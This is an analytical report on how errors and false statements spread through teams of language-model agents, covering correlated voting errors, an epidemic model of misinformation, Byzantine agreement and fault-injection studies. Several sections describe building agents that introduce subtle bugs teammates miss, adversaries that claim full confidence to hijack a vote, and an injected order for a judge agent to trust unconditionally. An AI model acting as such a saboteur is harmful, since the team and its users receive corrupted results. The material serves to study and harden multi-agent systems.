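Shared failures lower the score by less than three points with three voters and by eight points with nine. A test on 100 tasks would probably not detect the smaller drop.

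Voting among repeated answers from one model has a related problem. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, the accuracy of the vote converges, as the number of answers grows, to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. For example, a model might always be right on two thirds of a set of yes-or-no questions and right 40% of the time on the rest. A single answer would then be right 80% of the time on average, but a large vote would get only 67% of the questions right, because the majority would be wrong on every question in the remaining third. Voting is safer when wrong answers differ from one another, as they may in an arithmetic problem, because the correct answer can then win with fewer than half of the votes.

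A common way to express the dependence is an effective number of votes. If $N$ voters' errors have an average pairwise correlation $r$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}.$$

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. More attempts help little because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is 3.3 here. The paper also tried giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy to make the errors less alike, but found that this did not work.

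$N_{\text{eff}}$ describes how much the vote share fluctuates, and does not directly give the accuracy of the vote. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the accuracy limit for voters who share a hidden, normally distributed source of error. With unlimited voters of accuracy $p$, the majority is still wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{r}}\right),$$

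where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $r$ is now the correlation between the hidden scores behind the errors. For 80% accuracy and $r = 0.5$, this floor is 11.7%.

### How correlated the errors of language models are

Using models from different companies to reduce shared errors helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared companies and architectures. If that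 trend has continued, today's models may be less independent than those in the study.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent voters with the same individual error patterns. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

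The sentence pairs are a somewhat unfair test, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, and a "wrong" answer there is one that differs from the human majority. But the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate task with fixed correct answers. Using models from different families barely reduced the correlation, which averaged 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. Asking the models to reason step by step increased it.

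A third test had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5% and at least one model was correct on 98.4%. Some of the shortfall may come from weak models outvoting strong ones. A panel can still beat its average member, and comparing it with its best member is a little harsh because nobody knows which member is best until someone has checked the answers.

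These results make unanimous agreement in an agent team much weaker evidence than it looks. They may understate the problem, because the models in these tests answered separately, while agents in a team read each other's messages.

### How a false statement spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this reading with equations like those used for epidemics. The model tracks one false statement as it spreads through a team. In the forum example from the first section, the statement could be "the post with 900 votes is from this year". An agent has adopted the statement if its output asserts it or depends on it, but not if the output mentions it only to reject it.

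The team is a directed graph. Set $a_{ij} = 1$ if agent $i$ reads the output of agent $j$, and 0 otherwise. These entries form the matrix $A$. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the false statement in round $t$. Two constants describe the agents' behavior: $\beta$ is the probability that an agent holding the statement passes it to a given reader in one round, and $\delta$ is the probability that an agent drops it, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check. The update rule is

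$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\, a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term covers an agent that already held the statement and kept it. In the second term, each factor of the product is the chance that one neighbor fails to pass the statement on, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one succeeds. The factor $1-s_i(t)$ is there because agent $i$ can pick up the statement only if it does not hold it yet.

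The early risk criterion comes from looking at the first rounds, when every $s_i$ is small. Then $1-s_i(t)$ is close to 1, and products of two or more small probabilities are negligible, which leaves

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t).$$

Applying the same matrix again and again makes $\mathbf{s}$ grow or shrink, in the long run, by a factor of $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ per round. Here $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of $A$, its largest eigenvalue in absolute terms. If every agent reads $d$ others, it equals $d$. The false statement spreads when the factor exceeds 1, that is, when

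$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

Take three agents who all read each other, so that $\rho(A) = 2$, with $\beta = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.2$. The criterion predicts growth, since 0.6 is greater than 0.2. The first agent starts with the false date and the others without it. After one round, the first holds it with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.3. In the next round, the second agent's probability becomes

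$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.7\,\bigl[1-(1-0.3\times0.8)(1-0.3\times0.3)\bigr] = 0.456.$$

The third agent's is the same, and the first agent's is 0.674. The expected share of agents that hold the statement has risen from 33% to 47% to 53%, and it levels off at 63%. If the agents were much better at correcting themselves, with $\delta = 0.7$, the share would fall from 33% to 30% to 21% and then continue toward zero.

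The criterion does not work for a one-way chain. No agent in a chain reads a later one, so the graph has no cycle, $\rho(A)$ is 0, and the inequality can never hold. But with the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to their own chain ($\beta = 0.92$, $\delta = 0.005$), a false statement that starts with the first of three agents has reached an expected 94% of the team after two rounds. The inequality describes self-sustaining growth, which requires the statement to return to agents that passed it on earlier, but a false statement can ruin a pipeline like the forum team by reaching the end just once.

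### How well the spreading model fits

Xie and colleagues first calibrated the equations with a meaningless codeword. Teams of five agents exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 trials for each of four topologies. An agent counted as infected once its output contained the codeword. The fitted curves were close to the observed ones, with a root-mean-square error of about 3 to 7 percentage points.

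This is a weak test of the theory. Each fit adjusts two parameters to four data points, and none was tested on a topology outside its own data. Every agent in the fitted model also starts at the same average level, so the fit cannot show whether the equations correctly predict the statement's route. $\beta$ is supposed to describe the agents, while $A$ describes their connections, so $\beta$ should stay roughly constant when only the connections change, but it ranged from 0.37 in the fully connected group to 0.92 in the chain. Copying a codeword also differs from believing a claim, and the typical error rose to about 17 points on recorded runs with meaningful false claims.

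The researchers also tested how far a single false statement spreads in six widely used frameworks, with teams of three or four agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice into the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks every agent adopted it, and in the sixth 89% did, although the teams included reviewers. However, the result depends heavily on where the statement comes from. When the researchers inserted plain false claims as ordinary messages, the claims rarely reached the final result, except in one setting, where the rate was 47%. An agent has good reason to trust its own instructions, so the first test probably overstates how far an ordinary mistake would spread.

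The equations correctly imply that a supervisor is the most dangerous starting point in a supervisor-worker team. In two such frameworks, the infection rate was 100% when the statement started with the supervisor, compared with 10% and 16% when it started with a worker. For one of these frameworks, LangGraph, the values fitted to recorded attacks were $\beta = 0.47$ and $\delta = 0$. With these values, the update rule predicts that a statement from one worker would reach about 84% of a four-agent team within four rounds, but the measured figure was 10%. More persuasive wording in the attacks may explain part of the gap, but a supervisor that discards a worker's claim would also produce it, and the equations have no term for that.

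The rule also treats two neighbors who repeat the same falsehood as two independent chances to convince an agent. But an agent that has recognized the claim as false once will probably do so again, and one prone to the same error as its neighbors may accept it immediately. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. They also built a message filter based on the same equations, and this report covers its trials with the other correction methods.

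### Agreement despite arbitrary faults

An older result concerns participants that may behave in any way at all, including telling different things to different colleagues. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants, any of whom, like the commander, may be a traitor. They require two things:

1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
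2. If the commander is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

With unsigned messages, tolerating $f$ traitors takes at least $3f+1$ participants: four for one traitor, seven for two.

Three participants cannot tolerate one traitor. Suppose a coordinator sends Worker 1 the answer "Book B", and Worker 2 reports having received "Book A". Worker 1 cannot tell from these messages whether Worker 2 is lying or the coordinator sent two different answers. Because the coordinator may be reliable, the second requirement forces Worker 1 to use "Book B". By the same reasoning, Worker 2 must use "Book A" if the coordinator sent it that answer. An unreliable coordinator can therefore make two reliable workers disagree. Adding a third worker solves the problem, because each worker can then take the majority of three values: the one it received and the two that the other workers report. The general bound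 follows from the three-participant case. If $3f$ participants could tolerate $f$ traitors, three participants could each simulate a third of them and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

The proof that $3f+1$ participants are enough assumes that every message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, that a missing message is detectable, and that every participant can send messages to every other. It also assumes that loyal participants follow the procedure exactly. If messages carry signatures that can't be forged, $3f+1$ participants are no longer required.

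Ordinary software can provide much of this for a team of agents by authenticating senders, setting time limits and counting votes, so no language model has to follow the protocol itself. The software must still determine whether two free-text answers are the same.

None of this makes the agreed answer true. A "loyal" participant is one that follows the procedure, and it can still be mistaken. Lamport and colleagues explicitly do not define a bad plan. They argue that with a majority vote, a few traitors can change the decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and that neither option could then be called bad. That may be reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but not for a question of fact. "Book A" is still wrong even if half of the loyal agents believe the 900-vote post is from this year.

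Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that language-model teams often exceed the classical bound. However, they measured answer accuracy on ten selected questions per task, while the bound concerns guaranteed agreement.

Shared mistakes are harder to handle, because a protocol cannot detect an error when all participants follow the protocol and give the same wrong answer. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. A Byzantine protocol with nine participants tolerates two arbitrary faults, but on those 51 pairs it would have delivered the shared error to all nine. In the forum team, a program that looks up the date of the post could catch such an error, because it does not depend on the agents' answers.

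## Experiments with a faulty agent in the team

The equations represent a faulty agent as one that fails with some probability or one that may do anything. Experimenters have to build a faulty agent, and their results depend heavily on how they build it. Huang and colleagues built agents that make errors their teammates are unlikely to notice. Later studies used agents that answer at random, or models that are weaker than the rest of the team.

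### Two ways to make an agent faulty

Huang and colleagues' first method, AutoTransform, rewrites an agent's instructions. A language model identifies the agent's task, lists ways to get it subtly wrong, and adds them to the instructions. Their second method, AutoInject, alters the agent's messages on their way to the other agents, without changing the agent itself. The experimenter sets $P_m$, the probability that AutoInject alters a given message, and $P_e$, the share of lines or sentences it rewrites in that message. By default, it alters every message and rewrites a fifth of each.

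Instructions alone give little control over how many errors an agent makes. When the researchers asked a GPT-3.5 agent for syntax errors in 20% of its lines of code, the actual share averaged 1.6%. When they asked for 40%, it averaged 9.5% and ranged from 0 to 90%.

They tested six existing systems, two for each of three topologies:

- **Linear:** MetaGPT imitates a software company with five roles, and Self-collaboration is a chain of analyst, coder and tester.
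- **Flat:** In Camel, a "user" agent and an assistant take turns. In SPP, one model plays several personas.
- **Hierarchical:** MAD has two debaters and a judge. In AgentVerse, a leader recruits experts and a critic checks their solution.

In the main experiments, the agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and one agent at a time was faulty. The faulty agent was one that did the work, such as the coder or a debater, never the one that delivered the final result. The teams wrote code for 164 Python problems, answered 50 trick arithmetic questions, translated 100 Chinese sentences into English, and judged which of two chatbot responses was better in 80 cases. All scores run from 0 to 100.

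### Which teams lost the most

Averaged over both backbones, both methods and all four tasks, the faulty agent cost hierarchical teams 5.5 points, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. (The abstract gives these figures as percentages, but they are points on the 100-point scale. Relative to their clean scores, hierarchical teams lost about 9% and linear teams nearly 40%.)

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchy to a higher-level agent, such as the judge, who sees several versions of the answer from agents working on the same subtask. That is an argument for redundancy as much as for hierarchy, and the scores of the individual systems point the same way. These are for code generation with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject:

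| System | Topology | No fault | Bugs | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD | hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

When the faulty agent introduced bugs, MetaGPT, which is linear, and AgentVerse, which is hierarchical, both lost 23.2 points. The flat systems lost slightly more on average than the linear ones. MAD lost only 8.5 points. Its second debater writes a competing program, so the judge always has an alternative to the faulty one.

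The other three tasks provide even less evidence about topology in general. Self-collaboration and SPP only write code, so on those tasks "linear" means MetaGPT alone and "flat" means Camel alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the systems also differ in their prompts and roles, so they compared two four-agent teams on the arithmetic questions. A star, with one leader and three workers, fell from 36% to 30% under AutoTransform and 28% under AutoInject, while a fully connected group fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. The star lost less, but only by one or two questions out of 50. A supervisor also does not protect against every kind of fault. When Zhou and colleagues damaged messages, their supervised teams did as badly as their chains.

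The average loss was 22.6 points for code, 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging text and 4.7 for translation. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. One wrong line can make a program fail all its tests, while a translation with one bad phrase still keeps most of its score on an automatic similarity measure.

### Frequency, density and type of error

Huang and colleagues also varied how often AutoInject introduced a fault and how much it changed each time. The next table gives code scores averaged over the six systems with GPT-3.5; the average without a fault was 64.7.

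| Share of messages altered | 20% of lines rewritten | 40% of lines | 60% of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 52.9 | – | – |
| 60% | 47.5 | – | – |
| 100% | 39.1 | 29.9 | 22.8 |

(The published average for the bottom-left cell is 48.4, but the six scores behind it average 39.1.)

Huang and colleagues conclude that more faulty messages do more harm than more errors per message. They suggest that when one message contains many errors, the other agents notice and ask for corrections. The comparison between 47.5 and 53.8 supports their conclusion, since the expected share of bad lines is the same in both cells. But doubling either rate from 20% to 40% had almost exactly the same effect, and the number of errors per message mattered a great deal once every message was faulty.

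A simpler explanation is also possible, which is that the coder may send only one message per task. If AutoInject alters 20% of messages, most runs would then contain no fault. Frequency would determine how many tasks the fault reaches, and density how badly it damages them.

The paper defines the two types of error in an unusual way. Its "syntactic" errors violate logical or factual correctness, while its "semantic" errors are logically sound but are irrelevant or fail to carry out the instruction. Programmers call a missing bracket a syntactic error and a wrong calculation a semantic one. The prompts that generated the errors follow the programmers' usage. One specifies missing colons, missing parentheses and misspellings, and the other specifies bugs that produce wrong results, so the experiment compares ordinary syntax errors with ordinary bugs.

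Teams scored 47.8 on average with syntax errors and 39.1 with bugs. Huang and colleagues suggest that language models recognize syntax errors more easily because such code is unlike their training data. However, two thirds of the gap comes from Self-collaboration, which uses a compiler, and SPP and AgentVerse did worse with syntax errors than with bugs. The result is therefore better evidence that compilers help than that the models can spot syntax errors on their own. Adding a comment to the code that the bug had been corrected could mislead all six systems into accepting wrong code.

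### Faulty planners and helpful errors

A faulty agent near the top of a team can do more damage than one further down. Huang and colleagues tested this by corrupting two AgentVerse agents at once and giving the team the 50 arithmetic questions. Under AutoTransform, the team scored 16% with only the solver faulty, 14% with the solver and the critic, and 2% with the solver and the planner. Under AutoInject, the scores were 20%, 14% and 12%. Corrupting the planner instead of the critic alongside the solver reduced the number of correct answers from seven to one under AutoTransform, but only from seven to six under AutoInject.

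In code generation, scores were also lower when the single faulty agent directed the work than when it carried the work out. Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty user agent, which gives the instructions, and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. The text describes all four as AutoTransform results, but the assistant's and engineer's scores match the published AutoInject scores, so the comparison may mix the two methods.

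Some injected errors improved the results. In one Camel run, a program for Fibonacci numbers already contained an unnoticed wrong value, and AutoInject added another wrong line below it. The other agent pointed out the new error, and the first agent corrected both. Huang and colleagues also suggest that an odd error can interrupt the repetitive exchanges that debaters risk falling into when they share a backbone model.

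These explanations are plausible for single runs, but much of the overall improvement may be due to chance. Scores rose in 11 of the 72 combinations of system, task, backbone and method, and nine of those 11 were in translation or judging text, where faults do little harm. The largest gain, 12.1%, was in judging text and could come from four more correct judgments out of 80. The published tables give one score per condition, with no repetitions or confidence intervals.

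### What other models confirm or change

A better backbone does not necessarily make a team more resilient, because the faulty agent improves too. Under AutoTransform, the average loss rose from 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 to 18.2 with GPT-4o, which followed its corrupted instructions more faithfully. Under AutoInject, where GPT-3.5 wrote the errors for both backbones, the loss fell slightly, from 12.1 to 11.3. Both models are now several generations old.

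Huang and colleagues repeated part of the study with Llama-3.1-70B. Under AutoTransform, hierarchical teams lost 9.2 points, flat teams 37.8 and linear teams 61.9. Under AutoInject, hierarchical teams again lost the least (20.5 points), but flat teams lost more (40.2) than linear teams (35.1). With the reasoning model o1-mini, tested only on arithmetic, hierarchical teams lost 18 points under AutoTransform and 4 under AutoInject, while linear teams lost up to 64. Hierarchical teams therefore remained the most resilient with models up to 2024, but these tests include no model from 2025 or 2026.

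### Random failures and the search for better teams

In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a different fault, in which every agent has the same independent probability $p$ of giving a random answer in each round of discussion. The agents first answer alone. In two further rounds, they read the previous answers of the agents linked to them and revise their own, and then the team takes a majority vote. If $F(p)$ is the team's accuracy at error rate $p$, its resilience $R$ is the area under $F(p)$ from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$, divided by $F(0)$. The researchers estimate this area by measuring accuracy at error rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and joining the points with straight lines.

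For comparison, a single agent scores 0.5 if its random answers are never right, because its accuracy falls in a straight line to zero. A vote does much better even without discussion. Suppose $n$ agents are always right unless the fault strikes, no two random answers coincide, and the most common answer wins. Two correct answers are then enough, so

$$F(p) = 1 - p^n - n(1-p)\,p^{n-1}.$$

A team of ten such agents is still right 62% of the time when 80% of answers are random. Its resilience $R$, calculated at the same six error rates, is 0.82, and a team of twenty scores 0.89. Because random answers are spread across different options, a high $R$ does not show that a team can withstand the correlated errors of real models.

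Dividing by $F(0)$ also lets a team with low accuracy get a high resilience score. One example in the *ResMAS* training instructions has a resilience of 0.812 but an accuracy of only 0.406.

In tests of 30 random topologies on a task that requires a valid chess move, accuracy fell as the error rate rose, but teams remained much more accurate than a single agent. Resilience generally increased with the number of agents and links. Since adding either also raises the cost, Zhou, Liu and colleagues looked for the most resilient team with a fixed number of agents and a limit on the number of links.

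Testing one ten-agent team on mathematics problems can take hours, so they trained a small neural network to predict whether a team with a given topology would solve a given problem at each error rate. Its predictions were right 86% of the time on held-out examples. They then fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write topologies as lists of links. The model first learned the format from random examples, then improved through reinforcement learning that rewarded high predicted resilience and penalized teams that broke the limits.

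With the topology fixed, the method rewrites each agent's prompt. It runs the team on 32 training questions and collects cases in which other agents' answers corrected or misled the agent. GPT-4o-mini uses these cases and the linked agents' prompts to write a better prompt.

The researchers tested the method with Qwen2.5-32B agents in 27 settings: three tasks, teams of 10, 15 and 20 agents, and three limits on the number of links. *ResMAS* had the highest resilience in every setting, but its lead over the best competing method ranged from 0.002 to 0.091, with a median of 0.024. Extra links did little to improve the optimized teams. For example, the team of ten scored 0.813 on mathematics with 10 links and 0.806 with 30.

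Prompts seem to matter more than topology on some tasks. On mathematics, G-Designer, a competing method that optimizes only the topology, scored 0.48 to 0.57, while two methods that optimized only the prompts, on random topologies, scored 0.72 to 0.85. This may be because agents without suitable instructions adopt their neighbors' random answers, which would make discussion worse than a plain vote. The *ResMAS* prompt writer also has an advantage because its instructions include a warning that other agents' answers may be noisy.

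The topology generator transferred to programming problems outside its training data, and its topologies also worked for agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. In both cases the researchers re-optimized the prompts. They did not test any other type of fault, so it is unknown whether these teams would withstand an agent that subtly sabotages the work or an error that several agents share.

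The topologies produced by *ResMAS* seem to contradict the star experiment. In a published example, the method spreads the links evenly, while G-Designer connects many agents to one hub. The results probably differ because any agent can fail in *ResMAS*, including the hub, whereas Huang and colleagues left the judge or critic intact in their main experiments.

### Weaker models as Byzantine agents

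Zheng and colleagues compared teams of seven language-model agents with teams of seven "traditional" agents, whose answers the experimenters supplied directly. The traditional teams gave the right group answer with up to two malicious members, or three if every member was connected to every other, and failed with more. With six "malicious" members, the language-model teams still answered 70% to 90% of the mathematics questions correctly, depending on how the members were connected. These teams scored between 10% and 90% on a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

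However, the "malicious" language models were GPT-3.5-turbo agents answering as well as they could, alongside one GPT-4o-mini agent. Before any discussion, 63% to 71% of all the agents' mathematics answers were right, so the "malicious" agents must have been right more than half the time. The malicious traditional agents were always wrong. The experiment shows that a team of mostly mediocre models can do well, but it does not show that language models tolerate more traitors than the Byzantine bound allows.

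Without a fixed rule for combining answers, agents may fail to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on any number that one of them had initially proposed. With no malicious agent present, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds. The success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might exist reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added malicious agents, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also found failures to agree within the classical bound on faulty agents, and restored agreement in fully connected groups by adding a conventional filtering algorithm around the models.

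### Whether confidence can guide a vote

Zheng and colleagues also designed a rule that gives more influence to confident agents. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbor that is more confident than itself. The team then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

They measure confidence in two ways. In the simpler one, the agent rates its answer from 0 to 1. In the other, a classifier uses the model's internal activations, recorded while it writes the answer, to estimate whether the answer is correct. The classifier was trained on earlier answers marked right or wrong. On held-out data it was right about 85% of the time for mathematics and 93% to 95% for the harmless-question test.

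With the classifier, teams of one stronger and six weaker Llama models gave the right group answer to every question, although only one agent in seven started with it. The ten questions per task were ones that the stronger model got right and the weaker one got wrong, so a measure that only distinguished the two models would also have scored 100%. With self-rated confidence, group accuracy was 90% to 100% on mathematics but only 20% to 40% on the harmless questions.

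The rule is fragile because it compares answers by their average confidence, not their total. If six agents answer "Book B" with confidence 0.9 and one answers "Book A" with confidence 1.0, "Book A" wins, and in a fully connected group all seven agents adopt it.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that in a fully connected group of identical agents, giving more weight to confident answers improves the group's beliefs on average if confident answers are more likely to be correct. Real models may barely meet this condition. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running on a Ministral model reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 after debating hard arithmetic problems, but only 14.4% of their answers were correct. For a Qwen model, correct agents were only 1.6 points more confident than wrong ones. In more than half of the teams built on either model, every agent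 reported exactly the same confidence.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the self-rated version of the rule against agents that give a weak model's answers and always report a confidence of 1.0. One such agent in a fully connected team of seven reduced the agents' average accuracy on mathematics problems from 52.7% to 42.3%. Accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% on 30 commonsense questions with GPT-5 as the strong model, and from 61.9% to zero on competition problems with small open models.

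A more capable model did not help. In another test on competition problems, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked with three adversaries. All four solved every problem on their own, but after applying the confidence rule they got only 10% of the problems right.

Lee and colleagues propose that each agent should instead score its neighbors' answers itself, discard the worst and then revise its own. The four strong agents kept 93% accuracy with this method. It is an alternative to the confidence rule, but an overconfident agent could still reject correct answers. The researchers also did not test the version that reads internal activations, which an agent cannot falsify by claiming to be certain. However, neither rule was needed in the GPT-5.6 Sol test, because four of the seven agents started with the right answer to every problem and a plain majority vote would have scored 100%.

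## Experiments that corrupt instructions, outputs and model calls

Planting a faulty agent in a team shows how far the team depends on that agent, but not which kinds of damage the team can repair, because the agent may go wrong in several ways at once. Researchers therefore also inject one specific fault at a time. Jia and colleagues did this with MAS-FIRE, a framework from February 2026 that corrupts agents' instructions, outputs and message routes. AgentChaos, a tool from the same year, works one level lower and corrupts the responses that agents receive from their backbone models.

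### The fifteen faults of MAS-FIRE

| Category | Fault | What the injection does |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Inexecutable plan | adds circular dependencies or steps that need a non-existent tool |
| | Critical information loss | deletes constraints or parameters from the plan |
| Memory | Memory loss | deletes parts of the conversation history |
| | Context length violation | squeezes the history into too small a context window |
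| Reasoning | Hallucination | replaces facts with plausible false ones, or turns "likely" into a certainty |
| Action | Tool selection error | swaps the intended tool for a similar but wrong one |
| | Parameter filling error | puts a wrong value, such as a changed search term, into a tool call |
| | Parameter format error | breaks the form of a tool call, for example by removing a bracket |
| Configuration | Role ambiguity | gives one agent two conflicting roles |
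| | Blind trust | orders an agent to accept another agent's output without checking it |
| Instruction | Logic conflict | adds incompatible requirements to the user's task |
| | Ambiguity | replaces precise terms in the task with vague ones |
| Communication | Message cycle | sends a message back to the agent that wrote it |
| | Message storm | delivers the same message many times |
| | Broadcast amplification | sends a message to agents it does not concern |

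MAS-FIRE injects these faults in three ways. It rewrites prompts before the work starts (configuration and instruction faults), alters an agent's output before it reaches another agent or a tool (planning, memory, reasoning and action faults), or reroutes messages without changing their content (communication faults). A short program can delete history or break the format of a tool call, but faults that change the meaning of a text need a language model to write them, and Jia and colleagues used GPT-5-mini. None of the communication faults loses a message or removes evidence from it, unlike the faults that Zhou and colleagues studied.

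The researchers tested three existing systems, each with two backbone models:

| System | How it works | Tasks | Clean success, GPT-5 | Clean success, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | pipeline of software roles with a shared message pool | 164 Python problems | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | generator, judge and refiner in a loop | 400 questions about tables | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| Camel | "user" agent and assistant take turns | 251 tasks in a simulated online shop | 37.8% | 33.0% |

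### Which faults the teams survived

Inexecutable plans hurt MetaGPT badly. Its robustness score, the share of clean successes that survive the fault, was 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3 and 55.9% with GPT-5. Table-Critic kept more than 89% with either model. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the path of the work. In MetaGPT, each role hands its output to the next, and a bad plan stalls everything after it. In Table-Critic, a judge checks the answer and starts another round of refinement when it finds a mistake. (The abstract credits closed-loop designs with neutralizing "over 40%" of the faults that ruin linear workflows. This seems to refer to the gap of about 45 points between the two scores, which is not a share of faults.)

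When a plan lost essential information, MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its successes because later agents could find the missing details in the shared message pool. Camel, which has no such pool, kept about 67%. Shared pools also have a drawback, since Liu and colleagues found that agents reading them tend to reinterpret earlier messages.

False statements in an agent's reasoning did more damage, and the choice of backbone model mattered more. MetaGPT kept 45.3% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. According to Jia and colleagues, GPT-5 compared the false information with the original task and detected the mismatch. This comparison is easy for a programming problem with a precise specification but would not be for many office tasks.

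Errors in tool calls were the easiest for agents to repair. All three systems responded in at least 85% of runs, and whenever they responded they corrected the call. This is surprising for wrong values, which no parser would reject, but perhaps the agents noticed the odd results. Even so, in the worst case just over 61% of the runs with a response ended in success.

MetaGPT uses fixed program code to discard duplicate messages, detect circular ones and deliver each message only to roles that subscribe to it. Its robustness score stayed above 93% when Jia and colleagues injected duplicated, circular and misdirected messages. They could not inject these faults into the other systems, which have no separate message module. Since MetaGPT's filters caught every injected message, these runs were practically the same as runs without faults. The remaining loss of up to 7% is therefore probably ordinary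 run-to-run variation, so differences of a few points between other MetaGPT scores mean little.

When the user's instructions were corrupted, MetaGPT kept at most 13.7% of its successes and Table-Critic kept 16.7% to 40.5%. These low scores don't clearly show a lack of robustness. In one example, "Sort by revenue descending" becomes "Organize the data appropriately", which removes information that the agents need and only the user could restore. Some of the teams had no way to ask for it. In another, a discount function has to take 10% off orders above $100 but never more than $5. A programmer might reasonably treat the $5 as a cap, or might ask. The benchmark still expects the answer to the original task, so a team that asked for clarification would score no better than one that guessed wrong.

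### The judge with orders to trust

In Table-Critic, a generator writes an answer with its reasoning, a judge looks for errors, and a refiner corrects the errors the judge finds. MAS-FIRE tests the effect of blind trust by adding an instruction for the judge to trust the generator unconditionally, then planting errors in the generator's reasoning. The team can recover only if the judge ignores the added instruction.

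Table-Critic kept 22 of its 348 successes (6.3%) with GPT-5 and 221 of 313 (70.6%) with DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The different baselines don't explain it either, since DeepSeek-V3 kept about ten times as many successes despite starting with fewer.

Jia and colleagues attribute this to how strictly each model followed the corrupted order. GPT-5 followed it closely, so its judge approved the planted errors and the correction loop never started. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and questioned the suspicious reasoning. As evidence, they report that the GPT-5 judge accepted the errors in about 93.68% of failed cases. But that figure is exactly 100% minus the robustness score of 6.32%, so it looks like the overall failure rate and not a separate count of the judge's decisions.

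Huang and colleagues' GPT-4o teams lost more under corrupted instructions, which lends this explanation some support. The other results in MAS-FIRE are mixed. Blind trust reduced both MetaGPT and Camel to zero, so a disobedient model seems to help only when its disobedience can start a correction loop in the team. Role ambiguity also corrupts an agent's standing instructions. Under that fault, Table-Critic again did better with DeepSeek-V3 (91.1%) than with GPT-5 (79.3%), but MetaGPT appears to have done better with GPT-5 (31.7%) than with DeepSeek-V3 (24.0%).

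Two other explanations are possible. As a judge, DeepSeek-V3 may send back many answers, including correct ones, whatever its instructions. Or GPT-5 may be unusually bad at spotting these errors because GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same company, wrote them.

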